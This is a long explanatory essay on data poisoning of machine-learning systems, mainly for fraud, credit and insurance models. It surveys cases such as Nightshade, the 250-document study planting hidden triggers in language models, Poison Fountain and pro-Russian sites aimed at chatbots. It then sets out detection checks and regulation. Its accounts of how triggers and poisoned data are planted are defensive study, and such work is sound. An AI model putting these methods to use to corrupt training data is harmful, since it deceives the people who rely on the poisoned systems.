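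Bursztein recommends limiting how many training examples each user can contribute. If the filter accepted only five reports per account, the spammer would need 161 accounts. That would raise his costs but might not stop him, because criminals routinely buy and sell accounts on black-market forums. Bursztein therefore also recommends comparing each new version of a filter with the previous one on the same emails, and testing it on a carefully chosen set of messages before release.

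Success also tends to work against the spammer, because once his emails get through, thousands of real users can report them as spam, and the filter learns from those reports too. In the Milan experiment, by contrast, a theft continued to count as honest because nobody reported it.

Someone can also poison a spam filter to block legitimate email. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues at Berkeley showed that an attacker who controlled 1 per cent of the training messages could make the filter SpamBayes useless. They also designed an attack that stopped a victim from receiving particular emails. A contractor might use it to keep a competitor's offer from reaching a customer.

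Bursztein saw similar motives behind false complaints and ratings, which people used to damage competitors, take revenge or cover their tracks. He reproduces a black-market post about how to "use Google" to take out a competitor. Users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to push down the CNN app. He classes this as data poisoning too, but ratings can lower an app's average without changing a model.

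### Doctored files sent to antivirus companies

The best-known accusation of poisoning between competitors is against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky Lab. In August 2015, Reuters reported claims by two anonymous former employees that the company had spent more than ten years tricking competitors' products into flagging harmless files as malicious, mostly between 2009 and 2013. The article also appeared on iTnews as *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*. The alleged targets included Microsoft, AVG and Avast. Co-founder Eugene Kaspersky allegedly ordered some of the attacks, partly to punish smaller companies he thought were copying his software and partly to gain market share.

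The alleged method depended on how antivirus companies handle new files. They receive too many to examine by hand, so they share samples through services such as VirusTotal and let automated systems classify them. An attacker could add malicious code to a copy of a printer driver and submit it. The system would classify the copy as malicious and store a pattern for recognising it. If the pattern came from a part the copy shares with the genuine driver, the antivirus program would quarantine the genuine driver on customers' computers.

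Something of this kind happened to Microsoft in March 2013. *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* (Jia and Batchelder, 2013) reports that on 6 March someone fed the company's systems hundreds of specially altered clean files. The next day, its antivirus program wrongly flagged a Brother printer installer, an Epson service and a utility program. The error affected hundreds of thousands of customers, and Microsoft took up to eight hours to correct it. The paper uses the word "poisoned" but doesn't specify whether the system that learned from these files was a trained model or a set of fixed rules for generating patterns.

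In *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks*, the slides for their conference talk, Batchelder and Jia (2013) count about 300 altered clean files from the first weeks of the attacks and another 2,000 junk files from late April onwards. They assume the sender was looking for weaknesses in the automation, but they had not established a motive. The sender used Tor, a network that conceals where internet traffic comes from. Other companies passed the files on to each other, and two ended up in a set that an independent laboratory used to test antivirus products.

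Several competitors described similar attacks, but none of them named Kaspersky Lab.

| Company | What it said it had seen | Whom it suspected |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Hundreds and later thousands of altered files from March 2013 | Nobody. Batchelder told his staff not to look for the culprit |
| AVG | About four waves of bad samples a year for four years, ending in early 2013 | It declined to comment |
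| Avast | Altered network drivers, duplicated for several languages | Skilled malware writers who wanted some fun |
| Kaspersky Lab | Several dozen altered files before its own false alarms in November 2012, and more in 2013 | An unknown third party |

Kaspersky Lab (2015) called the accusations false and said it had never run a secret campaign against competitors. It acknowledged a public experiment in 2010, in which it uploaded 20 harmless files to VirusTotal. According to Reuters, Kaspersky declared ten harmless files malicious, and as many as 14 other companies copied this verdict within a week and a half. The company says that it wanted to expose this copying and that blocking the files hurt nobody because they were useless to anyone.

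Dr.Web, a Russian competitor, ran a similar test. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that the company had sent slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory, where seven products flagged them at first and half of the antivirus products did a week later. Sharov doubted that Kaspersky Lab had deliberately attacked anyone, and argued that such a trick works only on companies that don't check files themselves. The failure to check files may explain why the victims were vulnerable, but it doesn't rule out an attacker.

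In *The abracadabra of anonymous sources*, Eugene Kaspersky (2015) pointed out that his own products had wrongly flagged files belonging to the games platform Steam and two other services. He wrote that antivirus companies discussed the attacks at a private meeting in 2013 but couldn't identify the culprit. Some participants suspected another antivirus company, while others suspected a criminal group that was adjusting its malware to avoid detection.

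Two weeks after the first report, Reuters' *Kaspersky allegedly threatened to 'rub out' rival, email claims* (2015) described emails that Eugene Kaspersky had allegedly written in 2009. In one, he accused AVG of poaching his staff and said he wanted to "smack them with their falses", meaning false alarms. According to another, a similar trick had helped the company in China in 2002 and 2003. A Chinese expert told Reuters that Kaspersky Lab had published some fake detections there because a local competitor kept copying its real ones. The company replied that the emails might not be genuine.

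The strongest support for the accusation is that the ex-employees' dates match AVG's account. But the emails, even if genuine, don't confirm that Kaspersky Lab launched an attack on AVG. The former employees would not describe any specific attack in detail, and Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky Lab to the printer incident. It is well established that someone poisoned the antivirus companies' systems, but not that a competitor did it.

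### Artists who alter their own pictures

The trap that Kaspersky Lab allegedly set in China would have harmed only companies that copied its work, and their customers. Nightshade, a free program from the University of Chicago, applies the same idea to image generators. Its developers want to deter companies from training on pictures without permission (Shan, Ding and colleagues, *Nightshade*, 2023). A website can ask companies not to copy its pictures, but they can ignore the request, and artists have no reliable way to find out.

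An image generator learns from pictures with captions. An artist who posted cats captioned "dog" could teach it the wrong association, but a simple check of captions against pictures would find most of them. Nightshade instead starts with a real dog picture *x* and a computer-generated cat picture *a*. It then looks for a small change *δ* to the pixels that solves this problem:

minimise *D*(*F*(*x* + *δ*), *F*(*a*)), with *δ* small enough that people don't notice it

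Here *F* converts a picture into the numbers that an image generator uses to represent it, and *D* measures the distance between two such sets. The altered picture still looks like a dog to a person, and its caption is correct, but its numbers are close to those of a cat picture. After training on enough of these pictures, the generator draws a cat when someone asks for a dog.

In the tests, 50 altered pictures were enough for a success rate of 70 to 80 per cent, while simple mislabelling needed about 750 to reach 85 per cent. A model that had learned the wrong thing about "dog" also failed on related words such as "puppy" and "husky". Removing the pictures that a caption check flagged lowered the success rate by less than four percentage points.

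These small numbers depend on the design of the experiment. For three of the four models, Shan and colleagues updated a finished model on only 100,000 new pictures. They estimate that about 0.1 per cent of the pictures in a typical large dataset relate to "dog", which would be roughly 100 in an update of this size. One hundred altered pictures would therefore equal the number of genuine dog pictures.

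The fourth model, trained from scratch, gives a better idea of how many altered pictures artists would need against a larger dataset. The number needed for a 90 per cent success rate grew in proportion to the number of genuine pictures related to the word, and averaged 2 per cent of that number. The table applies this rule to a dataset of 600 million pictures, using the shares that Shan and colleagues measured. These projections are rough because the model learned from only a million pictures.

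| Word | Related pictures | Altered pictures needed (2 per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Alien | 72,000 | about 1,400 |
| Anime | 216,000 | about 4,300 |
| Dragon | 624,000 | about 12,500 |
| Portrait | 19.7 million | about 394,000 |

One artist could hardly supply 4,300 pictures, but several thousand Nightshade users could, if they all attacked the same word and taught the same wrong association, and if the company collected their pictures. Ruining a model for every request takes more pictures. In the tests, this happened when the researchers attacked 250 different words with 100 pictures each. The total of 25,000 was a quarter of the number of genuine pictures in the update.

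People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in the first five days. The downloads reflect artists' interest, not the number of altered pictures that ended up in training data. Shan and colleagues measured the effect on models they had trained or updated themselves, not on a company's released product. Nightshade could still achieve its purpose without damaging a company's product, because artists would get what they wanted if the company learned to recognise the altered pictures and left them out.

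### The 250-document experiment and Poison Fountain

An October 2025 paper by researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute seems to contradict the 2 per cent rule. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted hidden triggers in language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on 6 to 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words). About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a trigger, regardless of the model's size.

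At 1,000 tokens each, the 250 documents would make up about 0.004 per cent of the smallest dataset and 0.0001 per cent of the largest. Earlier research had assumed an attacker must control a certain percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison. Souly and colleagues conclude that triggers may be easier to plant in large models than people had believed. They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the additional training that adapts a finished model to a task.

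Triggers probably differ from Nightshade because they have no genuine data to outweigh. Nightshade's altered pictures have to outweigh the millions of genuine ones that teach a model what a portrait looks like. A trigger can be a phrase that nobody else writes, so a larger dataset adds nothing that contradicts it. The single false customer in the health-insurance experiment worked for much the same reason.

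The result is therefore of limited use to spammers, business rivals and protesters. A spammer could put a rare phrase in every email and report a few hundred of them as legitimate, but once the emails reached real users, those users would report them and train the filter to treat the phrase as a sign of spam. If a competitor or protester plants a trigger phrase in a chatbot, the attack does nothing until somebody types the phrase, which ordinary customers never do. The attacker could use it to embarrass the developer in a public demonstration, but not to make the product worse for everyone.

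The experiment nevertheless inspired a protest called Poison Fountain, which began in January 2026. It asks website owners to add links that lead AI companies' crawlers (the programs that collect web pages) to poisoned text. Briefly's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them* quotes a report by the technology news site The Register, whose anonymous source works for a major American technology company. The source also claimed that the project's members work for major AI companies, according to Futurism. If so, their method doesn't depend on their jobs, since anyone with a website can take part.

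Futurism describes the project as an attempt to sabotage AI models. Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026) adds that it is also meant to draw attention to how vulnerable they are, which is much easier to achieve. Both reports appeared within days of the launch, far too early to measure any damage, because a company would first have had to collect the pages, train a model on them and release it.

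The project also seems to expect too much from the experiment. According to The Register's report, as quoted by Briefly, the finding shows that a few malicious documents can "degrade model quality". But Souly and colleagues planted triggers, which need not make a model worse in normal use. To make a model worse at ordinary questions, Poison Fountain would have to compete with all the accurate text on the same subjects. It would also have to get past any filters the companies apply, whereas the researchers could put their documents straight into the training data.

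### Websites written for chatbots

Unlike the protesters, political propagandists want people to keep using the chatbots and believing them. The best-documented suspected case is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that spread pro-Russian claims and have no connection with the newspaper Pravda. The network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025). Axios reports in *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) that the sites mostly republish material from Russian state media and sympathetic commentators. The Decoder reports that the French agency Viginum traced the sites to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

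In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned that the network appeared to be writing for chatbots rather than people, which it called "LLM grooming". The evidence of intent is indirect, and the group's own researchers refer to a "potential intent" in their Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article, *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

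A month later, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) of NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories from the network. The chatbots repeated the stories in 33 per cent of cases. This figure covers only questions about these stories, not the chatbots' answers in general.

It is unclear whether this was data poisoning. Meduza reported that the network's articles had entered the chatbots' training data, but Sadeghi and Blachez refer to "retrieved data", which suggests that the chatbots looked up the articles when someone asked a question. heise online's *Poisoning training data* mentions both routes. The difference matters because finding a false article by live search does not change a chatbot's parameters.

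The timing suggests that at least some of the answers came from live search. The 15 stories dated from April 2022 to February 2025, and NewsGuard published its results on 6 March 2025, so a story from February could hardly have passed through training by then. *Poisoning AI Training Data*, a post by Schneier, quotes a journalist who published an invented ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself first. Leading chatbots repeated it in less than 24 hours. Search is the best explanation here too, despite the post's title.

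The chatbots could have picked up the older stories through training or through search. Asking the same questions with search switched off would help test this. If a chatbot still repeated a story, it must have learned it in training.

Training on false text can have this effect in an experiment. AIhub's *What is AI poisoning?* (2025) describes one in which researchers replaced 0.001 per cent of a training dataset with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat harmful medical errors, but did as well as clean models on standard medical tests. In the largest dataset that Souly and colleagues used, 0.001 per cent would be 2.6 million tokens, or about 4,000 articles of 650 tokens each. The Pravda network publishes that many in half a day, on average. Unlike the researchers, though, it can't be sure that its text is in the training data.

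Invented stories also have an advantage over false claims about well-known subjects. If propagandists make up a scandal, there may be no accurate reports about it, and a chatbot that searches for it will find mostly the propagandists' articles. Lawfare calls such gaps data voids and notes that a chatbot can repeat falsehoods from them even if nobody was trying to influence chatbots. The lack of competing text could also help a false story in training, as it helps a rare trigger phrase.

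The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If a chatbot finds the articles by live search, its developer can exclude the 150 sites and the effect should largely stop, unless other sites have copied the stories. If the model learned the stories in training, they will remain in its parameters even after the sites are blocked.

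## How the motive changes what to look for

A false label in a bank's table can look exactly like the true labels around it, whereas a propaganda site has an address and often a traceable owner. The bank can still work out what an attacker would have to do after changing the data, which depends on what he wants.

A fraudster needs the model to stay in use until he has collected, and collecting puts someone's name, bank account or delivery address in the payment records. A saboteur has achieved his aim once the model fails. He doesn't have to return or know anyone who benefits, and he may want the whole firm to notice the failure or want it to stay hidden for a year.

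The other motives leave evidence in different places. These are tendencies, inferred from a small number of cases and from what each attacker would need.

| Motive | Where the harm appears | Who gains | How long it has to last | Records that may show it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | In approvals of one kind of case, or of cases with a trigger | The attacker, accomplices or paying customers | Until the last payout | Payees' accounts, disputes, defaults, label edits |
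| Higher pay | In results that look better than the model's real contribution | The employee, through commission or a bonus | At least until the firm calculates the pay | Pay records, correlations between models, parameter changes |
| Revenge | Everywhere, or among the customers the firm values most | Usually nobody | Minutes for a crash, months for a slow decline | Logins, changes to code and labels, failed training runs |
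| Harm to a rival | Among the rival's customers or files | A competitor, through sales that are hard to trace back | Long enough for customers to leave | Who submitted the disputes, ratings or samples |
| Protest | In whatever data the protesters can reach, often public data | Nobody financially | Until the company or the public notices | Public appeals, sources of the submissions |
| Political influence | In answers or moderation decisions on a few subjects | A party, movement or government | As long as people trust the platform | Site ownership, publication dates, accounts that act together |

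### Following approved cases to the payee

The most direct check for theft starts from money the firm has already paid. An insurer could do it like this:

1. List the claims that the model has approved since its last retraining, and mark those that the previous version would have flagged.
2. Note who received each payment, which garage or broker took part, and which employee handled the claim.
3. Look for names, accounts and addresses that turn up more often than their share of all claims would suggest.
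4. Inspect those claims by hand, and follow them until any dispute or default appears.
5. If they turn out to be fraudulent, find out who labelled the similar claims in the training data.

Suppose the new model approves 90 claims that the old one would have flagged, and 24 of them come from one garage. If that garage handles 1 per cent of the insurer's claims, we would expect about one of the 90 to come from it. There may be an innocent explanation, such as the garage starting to repair a new type of car, so the inspection in step 4 matters. But the insurer has already narrowed a year of claims to 24 files without needing any new labels.

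TD Bank's investigators followed a similar route to the TransUnion employee, starting from an unusual number of bad loans at one car dealership.

Random checks are much weaker here. In the Milan experiment, one attack made about 64 thefts among 475,767 transfers. If the bank had phoned the customers behind 1,000 random transfers, it would most likely have found no theft. Outlier filters failed too, because the thief copied each victim's usual amounts and hours. He could not copy the receiving account, so a bank could look for accounts that suddenly receive first-time transfers from several customers who have nothing else in common. The thief can respond by using a different account for every victim, but that costs him money and involves more people who might talk.

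When the motive is higher pay, the person who gets the money is on the firm's own payroll. The equivalent check compares the rise in an employee's commission or bonus with what his model earns beyond what the firm's other models would have earned anyway. When the motive is revenge, normally nobody is paid, so the check finds nothing.

### Measuring errors segment by segment

A saboteur who targets the firm's best customers leaves no trail of payments but raises the model's error rate in one part of the data. To look for this, the firm takes recent cases whose true answers it knows and divides them into segments, for example by trade, region or type of shop. It then compares the model's error rate in each segment with the usual rate.

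Suppose a model is wrong 5 per cent of the time. An attack raises this to 35 per cent in a segment that holds 2 per cent of the inputs, and leaves the rest alone. The overall error rate becomes

0.98 × 5% + 0.02 × 35% = 4.9% + 0.7% = 5.6%

A manager who looks only at the total could easily put a change of 0.6 points down to chance. How many labelled cases would the firm need in order to rule chance out? Suppose it accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed (a one-sided 5 per cent test, since it looks only for increases), and wants a 90 per cent chance of an alarm when the attack is real (90 per cent power). With *p*₀ as the normal error rate and *p*₁ as the rate after the attack, the usual approximation for the number of cases is

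*n* = [1.645 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 1.282 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

For a change from 5 to 5.6 per cent, this gives about 12,000 cases if the firm knows its normal rate exactly. If it has to estimate that rate from a second sample of the same size, each sample needs about 24,000 cases.

For the segment, where the error rate rises from 5 to 35 per cent, the formula gives only 11 cases, but it is unreliable for such small numbers, so it is better to add up exact probabilities. With 14 cases from the segment and an alarm at three or more mistakes, the risk of a false alarm is 3 per cent and the chance of catching the attack is 92 per cent. With 13 cases, the chance of catching it is just under 89 per cent, so 14 is the minimum. A firm that draws its cases at random from all inputs would need about 700 to get 14 from this segment, which is still far fewer than 12,000.

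Like most segment attacks, the example fits sabotage better than theft, because nearly every payment in a typical segment is legitimate. To detect theft, the bank has to count known frauds instead and measure what share the model missed. If 20 of an evening's 10,000 payments are fraudulent, a segment of average risk with 2 per cent of payments has 0.4 frauds an evening, so collecting 14 takes about five weeks.

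### What it costs to search everywhere

Fourteen cases are enough only if the firm already knows which segment to test. If it tests 1,000 segments without suspecting any in particular, and each has a 3 per cent risk of a false alarm, it should expect about 30 false alarms alongside the one real attack.

A stricter rule avoids this. If the firm accepts a 5 per cent risk of at least one false alarm across all 1,000 tests, each test can have a risk of only 0.005 per cent. The firm then needs 35 cases per segment and raises the alarm at nine or more mistakes. The table shows the total number of cases needed if no case belongs to two segments.

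| What the firm tests | Labelled cases | Expected false alarms | Chance of catching the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One segment it already suspects | 14 | 0.03 | 92% |
| All 1,000 segments, 14 cases each | 14,000 | 30 | 92% |
| All 1,000 segments, 35 cases each | 35,000 | 0.04 | 91% |
| 14 cases each, then 35 new ones for every segment that raised an alarm | about 15,100 | almost none | 83% |

In theory, searching every segment therefore takes more labels than the 12,000 needed for the overall error rate. But if there were 1,000 separate segments, each would hold an average of 0.1 per cent of the inputs, and an attack on one that small would raise the overall error rate only from 5 to 5.03 per cent. Detecting that change in the overall rate would take about 4.5 million cases. In practice, segments also overlap, so one labelled case can be used in several tests. For example, a late-evening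 purchase of electronics in Lyon belongs to the segments for its hour, type of shop and city.

The motive can shorten the list of segments to test, either to those a thief could join or to the customers a saboteur would most like to drive away. Neither guess is certain, but testing 20 likely segments at 35 cases each takes 700 labels instead of 35,000.

Labels also arrive late. A lender that makes five loans a month in some segment needs nearly three months to make 14 loans, and then perhaps a year to see which borrowers default. By then a thief may have finished taking the money.

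Applicants whom the lender rejects never get a true label, because nobody finds out whether they would have repaid. A saboteur who teaches a credit model to refuse good customers can therefore keep the damage out of the repayment data. To detect it, the lender can approve a small random sample of the people its model rejects, or ask an experienced loan officer to judge those applications without seeing the score. Both checks cost money, and the loan officer may be wrong.

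The attacker may have changed the test cases too. Suppose the model wrongly passes five of the 14 claims, and the clerk who corrupted the training data has also recorded those five as legitimate. The test then shows no mistakes. Jagielski and colleagues proved that for some models no program can tell true labels from false ones using the data alone, so the firm needs evidence from outside the dataset. Somebody who cannot edit the training data should relabel the test cases using invoices, phone calls or bank statements.

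### Comparing the model with one trained on older data

A firm can look for suspicious changes before it learns the true outcomes if it has kept data from a period it trusts. It trains a second model on that data with the same software and runs both models on the same recent inputs. Where their decisions differ, it groups the cases by segment and payee and has people check the largest groups.

In the earlier example of an evening's 10,000 payments, suppose that two clean models would disagree on 1 per cent. In a segment of 200 payments, that means about two disagreements. If an attack has reversed the decision on another 30 per cent of that segment, there will be about 60 more, too many to attribute to chance. Investigators can use the comparison to decide which cases to examine first, although it cannot establish which model is right.

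The firm can train two models on the trusted data with different random starting values to learn how much they normally disagree. Otherwise it may mistake ordinary variation for tampering.

This check works well against theft, higher pay and targeted sabotage, because each requires the altered model to behave differently on inputs the attacker cares about. It works poorly against a hidden trigger that nobody has used yet, because both models give the same answer to ordinary cases. If the firm keeps running the older model alongside the new one, the first triggered payment should produce a disagreement, though a single disagreement among many payments is easy to overlook.

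The older data also becomes less useful as customers' habits change, so a model trained on purchases from two years ago will produce different results from the current one for many reasons unrelated to poisoning. Using more recent data reduces these differences, but an attacker may already have tampered with it. An employee who has been changing labels for three years will have corrupted the training data for both models.

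### Limiting what one account can teach

To guard against outsiders, a firm can limit how much training data it takes from each card, customer, shop or website, much as Bursztein recommended for spam reports. If the bank trained on at most five purchases per card, the thief who needed 51 honest purchases to get his phone payment through would need 11 cards.

The same method works against rivals who file false complaints and protesters with a few accounts each. It is weaker against a protest that thousands of real people join. It does not stop the clerk who changed three labels, because anyone whose job is labelling needs a higher ceiling than that. To check annotators, the firm can send a random tenth of the cases to a second person, then look at who disagrees with colleagues unusually often and whom those disagreements favour.

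The most detailed official advice on such measures is in *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI, the American cybersecurity agency CISA, and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. For material from the web, the agencies suggest trusting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites, so that an attacker would have to alter all of them. They also recommend combining several distinct models, because poisoned inputs may affect only some of them.

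Whether a combination of models helps depends on how the firm divides the data. If it trains five different algorithms on the same table, all five can learn from the same false labels. If it sorts the cards into five groups and trains one model on each, 51 purchases on one card reach only one model, which the other four can outvote. But each model learns from only a fifth of the data and will probably be less accurate.

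Timing can also limit an attack. The agencies describe attackers who edit Wikipedia shortly before one of its regular snapshots, so that the false text enters the copy before a volunteer removes it. They cite an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia this way. They suggest making the order of the snapshots unpredictable, or freezing edits until someone has reviewed them.

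A bank that retrains its fraud detector every second Monday has a similar weakness. It could leave payments out of training until they are, say, 60 days old, which gives customers time to report thefts. But the detector would then learn about new kinds of honest behaviour two months late.

### Recording and reviewing every change

To find out who changed the data, a firm needs records that the person who changed it cannot rewrite. The NSA and its partners recommend a log of data changes that people can add to but not edit. The firm cryptographically signs the original data, and whoever revises it signs the revision, so each change can be traced to the person who made it.

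A hash, a short code that a program calculates from a piece of data, helps to protect such a list because it changes if anyone alters a single character. Suppose entry 57 records that a clerk relabelled a fraud as legitimate at 18:10. Entry 58 includes the hash of entry 57, entry 59 includes the hash of entry 58, and so on. If the clerk later edits entry 57 to hide his name, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 58. To hide the mismatch, he would have to recalculate the hash in every later entry, and the edit would still be detectable if somebody outside his control had kept a copy of the latest hash.

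Before each training run, the software checks the database's certificate. The agencies advise the firm to abort the training and audit the whole database if the check fails. The check would expose an engineer who secretly edited the table, but it would not stop the clerk, because he has permission to change labels and signs his false ones properly. The log records what he did and when, but not whether the label is true.

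Somebody else has to judge that, which is the reason for two-person review. The reviewer needs to see the evidence for a change and its effect on the model's decisions. Two Sigma had logged requests for changes without reviewing their effect. Database monitoring and unexpected correlations between models reportedly exposed the altered parameters. A better request form would have shown the reviewer that a new parameter file made one model's forecasts nearly the same as another's.

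A bank that handles thousands of payments an evening can't review every label. But most labels never change after someone first records them, so the bank can concentrate on later edits, changes to parameters, and labels that one employee assigns unusually often. Few of the insider frauds in the 2012 study were known to involve collusion, which suggests that requiring a second person's approval would hinder many offenders, as long as that person actually checks what they are approving.

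Logs and review help against every insider, but they are especially important when the motive is revenge, because there is no payee to trace. The firm should keep the logs after an employee leaves, because that employee's labels stay in the training data.

### Running the training again

A firm can retrain a model and check whether it gets the same one if it has kept a fixed copy of the data, the version of the code, the settings and the random starting values. A team that did not build the model runs the training on separate machines and compares the new parameters and decisions with those of the model in use.

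If the results match, the model follows from the recorded inputs, but those inputs may still include false labels, and the rerun will have learned from them again. If the results don't match, somebody may have changed the parameters after training, altered the code, or corrected the labels to hide an earlier change. A hash taken on the day of the original training shows whether the data has changed since.

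Small differences can also have innocent causes, because some chips add numbers in a slightly different order each time. The firm should therefore run the same training twice itself and treat the difference between its two results as normal.

This check is best suited to secret parameter changes, like those alleged at Two Sigma, and to code tampering by an angry engineer. It takes little compute for a credit model that trains in minutes. For a model that occupies hundreds of GPUs for weeks, a full rerun may take too much compute, but the firm can repeat a short stretch of training from one saved state and see whether it reproduces the next.

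A supplier's model is harder to check this way because the supplier may keep the data and code secret. The buyer can still follow approved cases and test segments, since both checks need only the model's decisions and the true outcomes.

### Should a firm plan by access or by motive?

A security manager might object to starting with motives. The firm has a list of who can edit labels, but not of who is angry or in debt. Guessing at motives invites suspicion of quarrelsome employees, most of whom are honest, and will miss anyone whose motive is unexpected, but restricting access stops both the thief and the saboteur.

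The objection is right about prevention. Narrow permissions, signed changes and prompt removal of former employees' accounts should come first in nearly any firm. But some people need access to do their jobs, and the firm still has to choose how to monitor them for misuse. It can use the likely motive to rank the remaining checks. This requires estimating what someone in that position could gain, not guessing what a particular employee feels.

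A rough calculation shows how the ranking works. All the figures are invented.

| | Following payees | Rerunning training |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of the check | €60,000 | €40,000 |
| Yearly chance of the attack it is meant to find | 10% (theft) | 2% (secret changes to code or parameters) |
| Loss if nobody notices | €2 million | €1 million |
| Share of the loss the check prevents | 50% | 80% |
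| Expected saving per year | €100,000 | €16,000 |

This insurer should pay for the payee check and could reasonably skip the rerun, even though the rerun catches a larger share of the tampering it is designed to detect. At a trading firm that pays researchers by the profits of their models, an unnoticed change might cost €50 million. If the chance of such a change is 5 per cent a year, the rerun would save an expected €2 million a year, and there may be no outside payee to trace.

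The row of probabilities is the weak point, because nobody has counted how often these attacks happen. A firm can try several guesses and see whether the order of the checks changes. If the order stays the same, the firm can buy the top check with some confidence. Otherwise, cheap measures that work against several motives, such as logs and limits per account, are safer.

### Drift, and attackers with more than one motive

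Models can also get worse without an attack because of drift, the gradual change of real data away from the data a model learned from. This happens, for example, when customers start to buy more of their groceries online. As a rule of thumb, the NSA and its partners suggest that gradual changes are more likely to mean drift, while abrupt, dramatic ones are more likely to mean an attack.

The rule is reasonable for crude sabotage, such as scrambled labels, but someone committing fraud has good reason to work slowly. Zeng and colleagues cite research in which attackers caused long-term drift without triggering immediate alarms. They also cite methods that feed false examples into successive retrainings, so that the line between "fraud" and "legitimate" moves a little each time. FINOS similarly warns that the effects can stay hidden until a major failure.

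Abrupt changes can be innocent too. The agencies' examples of drift include a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres and a merger that changes how staff use a system. If a payment feed began to report amounts in cents, every purchase would look 100 times larger overnight. Retraining can also make a gradual change look abrupt, because a model that the firm updates once a month changes in steps.

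A firm can get better evidence by looking at what changed. It can first check whether the inputs have shifted, for example because a shop closed or a feed changed its units. If the inputs look the same but the labels for similar cases have changed, it should ask who assigned those labels. It can then train the model once with the suspect records and once without them. If the damage disappears without them, those records caused it, though whoever created them did not necessarily intend the damage. Payments to that person or their associates would be evidence of intent.

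The table at the start of the section is less reliable when motives are mixed. An employee with a grievance might sell label edits to a gang, which leaves investigators with both an angry insider and payees to trace. Any gain from Roger Duronio's bet against UBS PaineWebber would have appeared in his own brokerage account, so an investigator who followed only the company's payouts would have missed it.

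An attacker can also plant evidence of a false motive. A saboteur might relabel fraudulent claims from a garage he has no connection with as legitimate, so that the payee check leads to its owner. A garage's gain from a corrupted model is therefore a reason to examine the claims and the label history, but it doesn't prove that the owner arranged anything. Investigators should start with the most likely motive but keep the records they would need to test the others if the first theory fails.

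### What the official rules ask for

The agencies' advice on data security is voluntary. According to CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), they published it on 22 May 2025 for readers including operators of critical infrastructure, which in the United States includes financial services. Besides signed records, the agencies ask firms to protect data against insiders from the moment it arrives, clean it before every training run, and retest a model whenever new data or user feedback goes into it. For a fraud detector, this means retesting at each retraining.

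The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued jointly with two other regulators on 17 April 2026, does not mention poisoning or tampering, but much of its advice to American banks would still help. The regulators advise banks to compare a model's outputs with real outcomes, keep monitoring it after approval, and submit it to "effective challenge", meaning criticism by independent experts with enough authority to get changes made. They apply the same principles to data, parameters and complete models that a bank buys, and acknowledge that suppliers may withhold the underlying data and code.

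A bank could follow this advice and still miss an attack on one segment. The guidance describes errors that are material or that persistently exceed the bank's own thresholds, and an overall rise from 5 to 5.6 per cent may not meet either condition. The bank decides whether to test segments separately.

The guidance is also not enforceable. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, explains in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that a bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for ignoring the guidance. Regulators can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. The new text replaces guidance from 2011, and the OCC withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models at the same time.

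The regulators expect their advice to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also apply to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models. But small banks that train their own detectors are the easier targets for outsiders who want to poison training data.

CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported in June 2026, citing unnamed sources, that examiners had begun asking banks to map their use of AI in areas such as lending and to explain their controls on data and suppliers. The examiners were collecting information rather than prescribing methods.

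On 4 November 2026 the OCC announced a framework for examiners in a bulletin, *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026). The title is the US government's new term for artificial intelligence. The framework covers uses such as credit decisions and fraud detection, but it applies mainly to generative systems and to agents, which carry out tasks on their own, according to the framework itself (OCC, 2026). The April guidance excludes both kinds of system and remains the reference for an ordinary scoring model.

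Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate the training data. If a system keeps learning after release, the developer must also reduce the risk that its biased outputs become inputs for later versions.

Systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores are high-risk under the Act, but the same entry exempts systems that detect financial fraud. A model that decides on personal loans therefore falls under Article 15, while a bank's card-fraud detector normally doesn't, even though it may be the one retrained every week on its own mistakes. Other rules on banks' computer security still apply to the detector.

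Lenders also have more time than the original Act gave them. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the deadline for credit assessment from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The deadline for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, is now 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

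Even then, it is unclear how much Article 15 will do about insiders. It requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties", and a clerk who edits labels as part of his job is neither unauthorised nor a third party. The passage on data poisoning has no such restriction, so a regulator could read it as covering the clerk too.
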